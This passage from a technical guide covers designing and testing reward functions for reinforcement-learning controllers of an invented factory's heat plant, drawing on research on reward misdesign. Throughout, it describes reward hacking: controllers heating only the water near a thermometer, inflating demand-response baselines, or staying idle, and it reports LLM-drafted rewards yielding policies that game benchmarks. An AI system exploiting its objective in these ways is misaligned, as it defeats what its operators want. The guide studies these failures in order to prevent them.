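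No established method exists for this. The reinforcement learning researcher Brad Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, tells students that "there are no best practices" yet and offers a sketch. Designers choose the fewest outcomes that distinguish success from failure, combine them in a formula with adjustable weights, tune the weights until the formula ranks outcomes as they would, and evaluate the result. For a plant, an engineer can expand this into eight steps:

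1. State the outcome and who judges it.
2. List every quantity that operators would complain about.
3. Sort the list into the objective, limits and matters to monitor.
4. Express the objective in one unit where possible.
5. Check which terms the controller can affect, and through what.
6. Set the horizon and the value of stored energy at its end.
7. Write down how a lazy or perverse controller could score well.
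8. Revise, and repeat the earlier steps for whatever changed.

### From a first draft to a list of complaints

An invented factory has a gas boiler, a heat store, a 400 kWh battery and a CHP unit that burns 1,000 kW of gas to make 500 kW of heat and 300 kW of electricity. Software sets the machines every 15 minutes. The energy manager's first draft of the objective is "minimise energy cost":

minimise Σₜ ( 0.06·gₜ + pₜ·mₜ − qₜ·xₜ )

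Here g is the gas burned, m the electricity bought and x the electricity sold, all in kilowatt-hours. Gas costs €0.06 per kilowatt-hour, and p and q are the buying and selling prices of electricity. Unless electricity is worth more than €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the cheapest plan is to turn the heating off.

The company wants water hot enough for production and the building, at the lowest total cost over the year. The production manager judges whether the water is hot enough, and the energy manager judges the cost. If they disagree, the plant manager decides.

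The list of complaints should come from everyone affected by the plant. Few people have such a list ready, as Luo and colleagues found with their facility managers, so asking about particular incidents works better than asking about general requirements. Logbooks also help, because every manual override in them points to something an operator disliked.

| Complaint | Who makes it | Where it goes |
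|---|---|---|
| High gas and electricity bills | Energy manager | Objective |
| High monthly charge for peak demand | Accounts | Objective |
| Water below 70 °C, which slows production | Production manager | Objective |
| Water below 65 °C, which spoils the product | Production manager | Limit |
| Wear from starting the CHP unit | Maintenance | Objective |
| CHP unit stopped within three hours of a start | Manufacturer | Limit |
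| Battery ageing | Maintenance | Objective |
| Battery charge below 10% or above 90% | Manufacturer | Limit |
| Emissions from bought electricity | Sustainability officer | Monitor |
| Noise at night | Neighbours | Monitor |

The objective should include any quantity the company would accept more of for enough money. If nobody writing the objective has the authority to trade a quantity away, as with a safety rule or a warranty condition, it should be a limit instead. The factory monitors whatever it cannot yet measure or price well enough to optimise.

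Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a specification should describe methods as well as results. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) treats reward hacking as a reminder to specify how the system should reach the outcome. An engineer can follow both by putting only outcomes in the objective and using limits to rule out unacceptable methods. A bonus for filling the heat store every afternoon would put a method in the objective, and it would be wrong on days when the evening price is low.

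### One unit, counted once

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. They were surprised how many outcomes of driving already have a price. For instance, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure for weighing small changes in the risk of death. A factory would still normally treat safety as a limit, but it can price wear in the same way.

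If the battery costs €96,000 and should deliver 1.6 million kilowatt-hours over its life, each kilowatt-hour discharged causes 6 cents of wear. The first draft of the objective omits this cost. If the battery returns 90% of the energy put into it, a controller that buys power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and uses it when it is worth 12 appears to make 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour discharged, but it loses 5.1 cents once wear is included.

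A shared unit also makes double counting easier to see. If the gas price includes a carbon tax, adding a separate carbon cost for gas at the same rate would count the carbon twice. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained agents to run the battery of an office building with solar panels. Their reward includes profit in euros and additional penalties for electricity bought from the grid. The penalties make sense if the owner wants independence from the grid for its own sake, but they may count the same purchase twice if the aim is only to save money.

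### What the controller can affect

For each term, the engineer asks how the controller could change it and whether it is meant to do so that way. The controller can reduce the gas bill by running the machines better, which is the point of the project. It could also raise the temperature reading by heating only the water around a thermometer at the top of a tank. The engineer therefore uses a thermometer in the pipe that supplies the production hall, and counts its readings only while production draws water, because water standing in a pipe cools down.

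The factory also earns demand-response payments for using less electricity than a baseline. The controller could inflate that baseline by charging the battery during the hours used to set it, so the engineer leaves the payments out of the objective and the energy manager decides when to take part in demand response.

The plan covers 72 hours, so that a plan made on Friday afternoon includes Monday morning. In the objective, heat left in the store at the end is worth 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the cost of replacing it with the boiler, and electricity left in the battery is worth its expected replacement cost.

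The charge for peak demand needs separate treatment because it covers a whole month. The grid company charges €10 for each kilowatt of average demand in the month's highest quarter-hour. Suppose the objective adds this charge for every rise above the highest value so far, and that value resets to zero on the first of the month. The objective then credits the controller with a €500 saving for holding the first days' peak at 350 kW instead of 400 kW, even if the factory is bound to reach 400 kW later. The engineer can avoid this by starting each month's highest value at a level the factory is almost certain to reach.

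Knox also recommends separating the discount factor that defines the task from the one a learning algorithm uses internally. This factory's specification has no discounting. If an agent needs a discount factor to learn, the engineer treats it as a training setting and still judges the agent on undiscounted euros.

### Choosing weights by comparing whole weeks

Two terms, starts of the CHP unit and water between 65 and 70 °C, still have no price. An engineer could guess €2 per start and €0.50 per kelvin-hour. Those guesses are hard to check, but managers can usually say which of two weeks they would have preferred.

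The table shows five invented weeks. The managers prefer C and D to A, and A to B and E. Lower scores are better.

| Week | Energy cost | CHP starts | Kelvin-hours below 70 °C | Score, guessed weights | Score, revised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €12,000 | 10 | 0 | 12,020 | 12,100 |
| B | €11,800 | 40 | 0 | 11,880 | 12,200 |
| C | €11,700 | 25 | 0 | 11,750 | 11,950 |
| D | €11,900 | 10 | 40 | 11,940 | 12,080 |
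| E | €11,800 | 10 | 160 | 11,900 | 12,220 |

The guessed weights put week A last, although the managers prefer it to two of the others. Each of their answers narrows the range of possible weights. Since they prefer A to B, avoiding 30 starts is worth more than €200, so a start costs more than €6.67. Since they prefer C to A, 15 extra starts cost less than €300, or €20 each. In the same way, their answers about D and E put the cost of a kelvin-hour between €1.25 and €2.50. The revised weights are €2 per kelvin-hour and €10 per start, which matches the maintenance department's estimate.

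It is most useful to ask the managers next about two weeks whose ranking depends on which of the remaining weights are used. Week E scores better than B at €20 per start and €1.25 per kelvin-hour, but the order reverses at €7 and €2.50. The managers' choice between B and E would therefore rule out part of the range.

Sometimes no weights fit all the answers, often because a total leaves out something that matters. Knox and colleagues describe measuring a ride service by average progress towards the destination. A car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but the researchers would much rather use the second service. Similarly, 40 kelvin-hours could mean 40 hours at 1 K below target or four hours at 10 K below. If the production manager accepts only the 1 K drop, the specification needs a limit on how far the temperature can fall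 as well as a penalty on the total.

The comparison should include hypothetical weeks, such as one in which production stopped, because the old rules produced mostly similar weeks. The people judging the weeks do not need to know machine learning. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI expertise strongly preferred to specify goals but were equally capable of specifying and interpreting rewards. The judges do have to answer sincerely. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function's ranking matches a person's, and warns that the measure can mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person believes. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on the energy bill might rank the weeks by the bill alone.

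### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the top four in the table means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning. The examples apply the checks to a heat plant.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | A bonus for filling the heat store changes the best plan |
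| Wrong order of outcomes | A cold factory scores better than a warm one |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | A small saving outweighs a real chance of stopping production |
| Learnable loophole | A trained controller heats only the water around the thermometer |
| Missing quantity | Starting the CHP unit costs nothing |
| Redundant quantity | A carbon cost comes on top of a gas price that includes it |
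| Trial-and-error design | An engineer tuned the weights until one algorithm behaved well |
| Incomplete description | The documentation omits the time step or the discount factor |

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them in detail. For the nine where the calculation was possible, it compares the score of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the score of one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the better score. This can easily happen when a reward adds up progress. A car that earns 1 point for each of the four stretches of road it completes before crashing, and loses 1 for the crash, finishes with 3, while a parked car gets 0.

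The check on risk tolerance compares a certain outcome with a gamble. If B is the certain outcome, C a successful gamble and A a failed one, a reward is indifferent when the chance of success p satisfies

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A)

where G is the total reward. If a successful trip earns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, the reward favours driving whenever the chance of success is above 83%, so it approves of a car that crashes on one trip in ten. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real safety standards do not apply.

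Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach an inexperienced agent to stay parked, but they see this as a training problem. Designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the agent improves, without changing the definition of good driving.

### Two checks on the heat plant

Checking the order of outcomes reveals a serious fault in the factory's second draft. In a week with the heating off, the factory spends €7,500 on electricity and nothing on gas. The water soon becomes too cold to use, so production stops and draws no more water. The objective counts temperature only while production draws water, so the penalty also stops, after perhaps €160. The total is about €7,660, far better than week A's €12,100. The 65 °C limit would not prevent this because it uses the same reading.

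The engineer changes the rule to count temperature in every scheduled production hour, and arranges a small constant flow past the thermometer. With 80 scheduled hours and water at 20 °C, the penalty is about €8,000. The week now scores 15,500, which ranks it correctly.

The objective also fails the check on risk tolerance. Running the heat store almost empty every morning saves €30 a day. If the boiler fails while the store is empty, the water is 10 K too cold for six hours, which costs €120 under the objective. A controller would take that gamble unless the boiler fails on more than one day in four. But the resulting stoppage would cost the company €15,000, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the boiler fails less than once in 500 days. If it fails four times a year, stoppages cost the company an average of about €164 a day, compared with the €30 saved.

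The engineer could add €15,000 for each stoppage, but this would help only if the simulator included boiler failures at a realistic rate. It is simpler to require the store to hold at least 800 kWh at all times, enough to supply production until a standby boiler is running.

### Thinking like a bad controller

Looking for loopholes on paper is faster than looking for them in training. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), which presents an industrial control benchmark, notes that finding out whether an agent is learning anything meaningful from its reward often takes a long time, partly because agents might exploit unforeseen aspects of the reward or the simulation.

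A lazy controller does as little as possible, which here means leaving the battery idle and heating everything with the boiler. If that costs €12,300 a week and the best simulated plan costs €11,950, the project can save at most €350 a week. Lee and colleagues advise energy companies to ask at the start whether marginal improvements would bring high returns. If not, the factory may be better off with its old rules.

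A perverse controller meets every written requirement in a way that nobody wants. The engineer and the operators find three examples:

| Strategy | Why it scores well | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Let the offices go cold on Sunday | Temperature counts only in production hours | Supply water at 55 °C or more at all other times |
| Heat the network to 95 °C when heat is cheap | The pipes become a free heat store | Upper limit of 85 °C |
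| Run the CHP unit with no use for its heat, to avoid another start | With electricity at 17 cents, an hour of this costs €9 and a start costs €10 | Record the wasted heat and decide whether to allow it |

Knox and colleagues suggest a test for a suspected loophole. The engineer scores a period that contains the bad behaviour, removes the behaviour with as few changes as possible, and scores the period again. If the original gets the better score, there is probably a loophole. For the CHP unit, this means comparing an hour of wasted heat with the same hour after a stop and a restart. The difference is only €1, so the managers might reasonably prefer to forbid the waste.

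### The revised specification

The objective for each 72-hour plan is now

minimise Σₜ ( 0.06·gₜ + pₜ·mₜ − qₜ·xₜ + 10·nₜ + 0.06·zₜ + 2·kₜ ) + 10·r − 0.067·S − v·B

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| g, m, x | Gas burned, electricity bought, electricity sold | kWh |
| p, q | Buying and selling prices of electricity | € per kWh |
| n | Starts of the CHP unit | Number |
| z | Electricity discharged from the battery | kWh |
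| k | Shortfall below 70 °C in scheduled production hours | Kelvin-hours |
| r | Rise in the month's peak demand above its starting level or the highest value since | kW |
| S, B | Heat and electricity stored at the end | kWh |
| v | Expected cost of replacing the stored electricity | € per kWh |

Every term is in euros. The plan must also respect these limits:

- The supply water is at least 65 °C in scheduled production hours, at least 55 °C at other times, and never above 85 °C.
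- The heat store holds at least 800 kWh, except after a boiler failure.
- The CHP unit runs for at least three hours after each start.
- The battery holds between 40 and 360 kWh.

If no plan meets the limits, control returns to the old rules. The factory monitors emissions, wasted heat, noise complaints and manual overrides. The specification also names the people who judge the outcome and records the reason for each number, so a successor can tell which numbers to change when the gas contract or production schedule changes.

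### How designers usually work

Most designers use trial and error instead. They write a reward, train an agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the reward until they are satisfied. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of 24 experts surveyed had designed their most recent reward this way.

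They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to design a reward for a simple simulated animal. The animal lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The participants chose one reward value for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with an algorithm and its settings.

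For 53% of the submitted rewards, the best policy differed from the intended one in at least one layout. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points at every step, even though each number looks sensible. The participant had ranked the situations one by one without adding up the points over time. Among participants, 83% reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. These results support comparing whole weeks of plant operation instead of scoring individual states.

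Booth and colleagues also found that designing a reward by trial and error can fit it to one algorithm. They examined 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In another experiment, with 5,196 rewards, using a different discount factor or learning rate almost completely changed which rewards worked best.

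The study gave participants an hour on one small task, so its percentages may not apply to engineers who spend months on a plant. The task was also much simpler than a heat network, and the participants knew exactly what counted as success. A factory that changes its learning algorithm should therefore expect to retune any rewards it added to speed up learning, but not the price of a cold hour.

Some energy researchers do begin with operators' knowledge. In *Development of the Reward Function to support Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Landry, McArthur and colleagues designed a reward for a machine that cools a university laboratory building and reuses the heat. Operators told them that when the compressors are off, the machine saves nothing and heat can leak out of the main heating system. They also said that repeatedly switching between two compressors and none strains the equipment.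 The team set a large penalty for stopping the last compressor and a larger one for stopping both at once. It also limited the temperature settings to ranges such as 48.9–60 °C for the hot water, and allowed changes only in steps of 0.56 °C.

The formula still leaves out part of the complaint. The team's table of rewards gives neither a reward nor a penalty when the compressors stay off, so the continuing heat leak barely lowers the agent's total reward. The paper presents the design before deployment, so it does not show whether this omission mattered. Matching each complaint to the term that covers it would expose such a gap.

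### Learning the objective from people

Software can also infer an objective from people's behaviour or choices. It can search records of how operators ran a plant for a reward function under which their decisions make sense. It can also fit a reward function to people's preferences between pairs of weeks, much as the managers' answers narrowed the range of the two weights.

Knox and colleagues point out that these methods traditionally learn only the weights of quantities that someone has already chosen. If nobody lists wear, the software cannot learn that wear matters. A neural network could avoid this restriction, but the result would be hard to interpret. There is also no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true objective. Knox and colleagues suggest applying their sanity checks to learned rewards too.

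Demonstrations in plants can also misrepresent what operators care about. If operators never used the heat store to respond to electricity prices, the software may infer that they did not care about prices, when they actually had no time to follow them. Knox argues that a well-formulated reward can produce far better performance than people could demonstrate or identify through preferences.

Another option is to postpone the choice of weights. *Flexible and Adaptive Manufacturing by Complementing Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Planning* (2023) describes robots that learn several policies, each balancing the aims differently, so that the operator can pick one. This suits people who find it easier to choose between results than to choose weights. But if the aims leave out a quantity, every policy may neglect it.

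### Treating the written objective as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations. The method infers which true objectives could explain that reward and plans cautiously in new situations.

Suppose the factory's engineer wrote and tested the objective in winter, when every kilowatt-hour of heat had a use. "Lowest cost" and "lowest cost without wasting heat" would have led to the same plans, so the formula is equally good evidence for both. In summer, with electricity at 25 cents, the CHP unit would earn €15 an hour even if all its heat were wasted. A controller that follows the formula literally would run the unit, while a cautious one would leave it off because running it is wrong under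 one of the two readings. If the company doesn't mind wasting the heat, this caution costs it €15 an hour. The method also depends on which objectives it considers, so it cannot protect the neighbours from noise if none of them includes noise.

Many rewards worked only in the easy layouts, which supports this view of written rewards, as Booth and colleagues note. Two related methods change how designers work. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each situation, such as winter and summer, and software combines them into an estimate of the shared aim. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), software searches for situations likely to expose a flaw, so that the designer can revise the reward before deployment. In tests with simulated designers, this worked better than choosing situations at random or by apparent difficulty.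 One situation that exposed a flaw was an almost empty road with two other cars, where the reward led to a crash. For a heat plant, a mild day in April might reveal more than the coldest day of the year.

### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can write reward functions as code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh, compares methods that automate the trial and error of designing rewards. A language model writes several candidate rewards, software trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most promising reward after seeing the results. In one test, a simulated robot had to press a button. Agents trained on the best of eight candidate rewards in one round succeeded in 89% of attempts, while those trained on the worst never succeeded.

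The paper says that rewards produced this way typically raise benchmark scores far more than human-written ones do, but the scores did not reliably correspond to what people wanted. On two tasks where a humanoid robot should walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reference reward. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural, though two raters from the research team are a small panel. Another example does not depend on their opinion. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

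The language models were only part of the problem. The researchers wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much of the reference reward as the trained robots. Some of the compared methods replace the benchmark score with a model's judgement of a video, but a video does not show contact force, and it would not show wear in a CHP unit.

All of these tests used simulated robots, so they don't show how often this approach would succeed in energy plants. But it would still depend on a good score. A language model that revises a reward until the simulated energy bill falls would repeat the faults of the factory's first draft, and do so faster. It would be safer to have people write and approve the revised specification, keep it as a fixed score, and let the model propose only temporary rewards that help an agent learn. Engineers could also ask a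 language model to suggest complaints and perverse strategies, since a bad suggestion would only waste the time it takes to reject it.

### Whether a list of steps can be enough

No list of steps can foresee every loophole. Skalse and colleagues' proof that almost every proxy is hackable supports this. No controlled trial has shown that plants with carefully specified objectives do better than plants whose engineers used trial and error. A long checklist may also make a team overconfident.

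Still, many real faults are easy to find. Seven of nine published driving rewards failed a check that takes a few lines of arithmetic. Trial and error also misses loopholes, because it reveals only the ones that one algorithm happens to find during testing.

Limits can help against strategies that nobody predicted. The 65 °C limit rules out cold water whether the cause is an idle boiler, an empty store or something the engineer never considered. But a limit is only as reliable as its measurement, as the week without heating showed, so a critical limit should have a second sensor that the objective does not use. Engineers can also restrict what the controller can change, for example by leaving the standby boiler under the old rules.

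When a new loophole appears, the engineer has to decide whether to change the objective or the training. Knox and colleagues consider it legitimate to revise the objective when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of good performance. If the managers see a week of wasted heat and realise that they object to it, the engineer should revise the specification. If the agent has merely failed to learn that cold water is expensive, the engineer should change the training and leave the price alone.

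## Testing an objective before and during operation

The hypothetical factory's specification passed its checks on paper, but its engineer does not yet know what a strong optimiser will do with it. The engineer first tests the formula itself, then runs tests in a simulator and finally on the plant.

### Scoring good and bad weeks

Before training anything, the engineer can write out some good and bad operating histories, score them with the objective and compare the ranking with the managers' own. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* measures the agreement with its trajectory alignment coefficient (a trajectory is one operating history):

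(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the objective and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the objective, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Full agreement gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1.

The factory's managers preferred weeks C and D to A, and A to B and E, which orders eight pairs of weeks. The guessed weights rank four of these pairs correctly and four wrongly, so their coefficient is 0. The revised weights rank all eight correctly and score 1. But the second draft of the objective, which used the revised weights, still gave its best score to a week with the heating off. Including that week adds five pairs, all of which the draft ranks wrongly, so the coefficient drops to (8 − 5)/13, or 0.23. It returns to 1 once the objective counts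 temperature in every scheduled production hour.

A high coefficient therefore means little unless the list includes very different histories. The researchers generated their histories with agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test task, the coefficients from 12 histories correlated closely with those from 1,200. They also proved that, in a process that never ends, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if both histories in each pair start from the same state. If the histories are separate weeks, both histories in each pair should also end with the heat store equally full.

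The coefficient weights every reversal equally. Twenty histories make 190 pairs, so ranking one ruined week above one mediocre week lowers the coefficient by only about 0.01. The engineer should check the individual reversed pairs as well as the coefficient.

In a user study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience repeatedly chose between two rewards for the hungry and thirsty animal that Booth and colleagues had used. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. These conditions favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success and so contained no human error.

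*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated moon lander. This time a person had ranked the examples. The resulting agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. Only six people saw the coefficient and five did not, and the reported spread implies that one of those five succeeded almost always and the other four almost never. The coefficient looks useful, but the size of its benefit is uncertain. It saved little work, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

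### Attacking the objective in simulation

The engineer next tries to break the objective by optimising it harder than is planned for the plant, with longer training, larger networks, shorter time steps and several algorithms. Pan and colleagues found that true performance can collapse suddenly as optimisation gets stronger, which is a reason to test beyond the intended strength. An operator and the engineer then look through the best-scoring weeks hour by hour to see what produced each score.

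They also need measures that are not part of the objective. Suppose the factory has a second thermometer at the far end of the production hall, and the engineer scores saved versions of an agent. The figures are invented, and lower is better in both columns.

| Version | Weekly score | Kelvin-hours too cold at the second thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 12,250 | 25 |
| After 100,000 steps | 12,150 | 22 |
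| After 200,000 steps | 12,050 | 20 |
| After 400,000 steps | 12,000 | 48 |
| After 800,000 steps | 11,970 | 130 |

Both measures improve up to 200,000 steps. After that the score keeps improving while the hall gets colder, so the engineer should compare versions from just before and just after that point to see what the agent started doing. Using the 200,000-step version would avoid the symptom but leave the fault in the objective. It would also mean using the second thermometer to choose a version. A team that chooses versions by a measure can itself end up exploiting that measure, so it should keep at least one measure out of the selection.

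Public test beds offer examples of such measures. BOPTEST simulates heating and cooling in individual buildings. *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, from the international building simulation association IBPSA, defines BOPTEST's indicators. *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking* (Nweye and Nagy, 2024) describes a test bed for groups of buildings with batteries, heat stores and solar panels. Grid2Op simulates power grids.

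| Test bed | Separate measures |
|---|---|
| BOPTEST | Discomfort, air quality, energy, cost, emissions, peak demand, computing time |
| CityLearn | Cost, emissions, discomfort, electricity use, average daily peak |
| Grid2Op | Any extra rewards that the user selects |

In one CityLearn simulation, an agent controlled a heat pump cooling a house in Texas. Raising the penalty for overcooling from 1 to 12 cut electricity use by 12% but increased discomfort by 98%. A penalty of 3 reduced both electricity use and discomfort by 3%. Someone comparing these settings by electricity use alone would have chosen 12, the worst one for the residents' comfort.

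Standard indicators have gaps too. BOPTEST averages discomfort over all zones, so one room that is 5 K too cold scores the same as ten rooms that are each 0.5 K too cold. Its core indicators don't include equipment starts, so a plant with a CHP unit would have to add them.

According to Grid2Op's *Reward* documentation, competitors may change the reward their agent trains on, but the organisers compute the score themselves and overwrite any changes competitors make to it. A factory could separate these roles in the same way by having someone outside the project calculate the final measures.

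### Comparing with the old rules and with doing nothing

*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) supplies baselines for comparing scores: four simple controllers and an "All Off" policy that never runs the plant. If All Off beats a sensible controller, the objective is probably broken. The organisers tried to prevent All Off from scoring well by making the comfort penalty grow without limit and by requiring minimum ventilation whenever an air handler runs. None of the simple controllers was best in every building and climate, so comparison with only one of them can make a new controller look better than it is.

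*Counter-Dyna* (2026) found on BOPTEST that all of its learning agents were much cheaper than a basic feedback controller, but some were no more cost-effective than a rule-based one. In the CityLearn tests, both learned and rule-based controllers that managed only a hot-water tank cost slightly more than no control. The tank was small and the house used little hot water.

A power grid can often run for hours without intervention, so doing nothing is a real strategy. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) gives this strategy a score of 0 on a scale from −100 to 100, based on the costs of energy losses, interventions and blackouts. According to van der Sar and colleagues, −100 means an immediate blackout and 80 means finishing the scenario safely. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports survival time alongside this score. Doing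 nothing kept the grid running for a median of 229 steps, compared with 1,014 for a greedy rule and 1,232 for the best agent in the paper's main comparison. The greedy rule therefore achieved most of that agent's improvement over doing nothing.

The ratio of a controller's reward to a baseline's can change even when neither controller behaves differently. *Building2Building* (2026) divides a controller's total reward by that of a standard reactive controller. If the totals are −95 and −100, the ratio is 0.95. Adding 101 to both totals raises the ratio to 6, although over periods of equal length this constant has no effect on behaviour. The difference between the totals, in euros, avoids this problem because the constant cancels out.

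The last simulated test repeats the comparison in a second simulator, built separately if possible. A gain that disappears there probably came from an error in the first simulator.

### From advice to control

On the plant, the controller can start by only recommending settings, based on live data, while the old rules run the machines. Operators record each recommendation they would refuse and why. A refusal may reveal a problem that nobody listed, such as a pump that vibrates badly at one speed. However, operators cannot observe how the plant would respond to settings that nobody tries, so a month without refusals provides little evidence about cost or temperature.

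The engineer can then give the controller limited authority, for example to change the supply temperature by up to 2 K and schedule the battery, while the old rules still control the CHP unit. An objective that is harmless with a 2 K limit may cause harm with a 10 K limit, so each increase in authority needs a new test.

At every stage, the old rules should take over automatically if a critical reading leaves its range, a sensor fails or the software stops responding. Staff should test this by disconnecting a sensor. They also have to count the hours under the old rules when they judge the new controller. Suppose the plant costs 100 a day on average under the old rules. With the new controller in charge it costs 95 a day, but 10% of the time the controller causes problems and the old rules have to take over, at a cost of 140 a day. The average is then 99.5. Leaving out the hours under the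 old rules would make the saving look like 5% instead of 0.5%.

### Alternating trials

Weather and production vary from week to week, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviewed 12 field studies of heating control, of which only five lasted more than two weeks. Studies that controlled whole buildings and compared measurements with a measured baseline reported average savings of 15%. The average was 26% in studies that used a simulation for comparison, and 36% in those that controlled only part of a building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes the problem with testing only part of a building. One likely cause is that a room kept cooler draws heat from neighbouring rooms, whose heating is not counted.

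It is better for the old and new controllers to take turns. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* tested several controllers in four houses for 48 days. The houses had different batteries and solar panels, so the researchers moved each controller to another house every day at 3 p.m., when few cars were charging.

Alternating between controllers creates a new loophole if one controller's decisions affect the next one's costs. The invented factory spends about €1,700 a day on energy and wear. If a controller ends its day with 2,000 kWh less in the heat store than at the start, it avoids €134 of heating, but refilling the store the next day adds €134 to the costs under the old rules. The controller then appears €268, or 16%, cheaper than the old rules, although the factory has saved nothing. Engineers can charge each controller for the change in stored heat, or exclude the first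 hours after every switch from the comparison.

A fixed schedule can also coincide with a weekly pattern in production, so *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) makes the length of each turn random. A switch is unlikely until a turn has lasted about as long as the carry-over from the previous one, and much more likely afterwards. With the recommended settings, about 83% of turns outlast the carry-over, and the average turn is 1.9 times its length, or about 45 hours for a store whose effects last a day.

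### How many days a trial needs

Suppose the factory wants to detect a saving of 5%. Even after an adjustment for weather and production, its daily cost varies with a standard deviation of 10%. If the days are independent, the number needed for each controller is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)²

where σ is the daily variation and δ the saving. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real.

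| Daily variation | Days per controller | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 252 | 504 |
| 10% | 63 | 126 |
| 5% | 16 | 32 |

The factory needs a trial of about four months. With three days per controller, as in Darmstadt, the margin of error would be about ±16 percentage points. A good adjustment for weather is worth the effort, because halving the variation cuts the trial to a quarter of its length. Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012) developed statistical comparisons for this purpose in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*. A shorter trial can detect a large saving. *Energy-Efficient Building HVAC Control Using Hybrid System LBMPC* (2012) compared 8 days of a new controller with 22 days of the old one and found a saving of 1.53 MWh a day (p = 0.002).

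A trial long enough to measure savings can still be too short to establish safety. If the new controller runs for 63 days without a serious violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as one day in 21, at 95% confidence. A winter trial also doesn't show how the controller will perform in summer. After the trial, the factory can keep running the old rules on one randomly chosen day in ten to continue comparing the two as prices and equipment change.

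### Automatic detectors

Software that detects reward hacking would save much of this work. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a July 2025 preprint by Shihab, Akter and Sharma, combines six detectors. One flags episodes with an unusual ratio of proxy to true reward, another flags a weakening correlation between the two, and a third flags odd sequences of actions. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the combined system's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes (its recall).

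All the evidence comes from simulations: Atari games, simulated robots, grid mazes and three environments that the researchers built to provoke hacking. Two of the main detectors also have to compare the proxy with the true reward, which a plant can rarely measure. A plant that could measure it would have little need for these detectors.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It describes 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms, with ten runs of each combination, which is about 20 episodes per run. Yet it reports that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, which is possible only if the researchers kept a small sample of episodes from much longer runs. It also reports that 21.3% of the 2,156 labelled episodes contained hacking, but elsewhere describes all 2,156 as "non-hacking". Until someone repeats the work, the two headline figures are weak evidence.

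Even if the detector's reported figures are right, they depend on how common hacking is. With 21.3% of episodes hacked, they imply a false alarm in about 6.1% of normal episodes. The table applies the same detector to 10,000 episodes.

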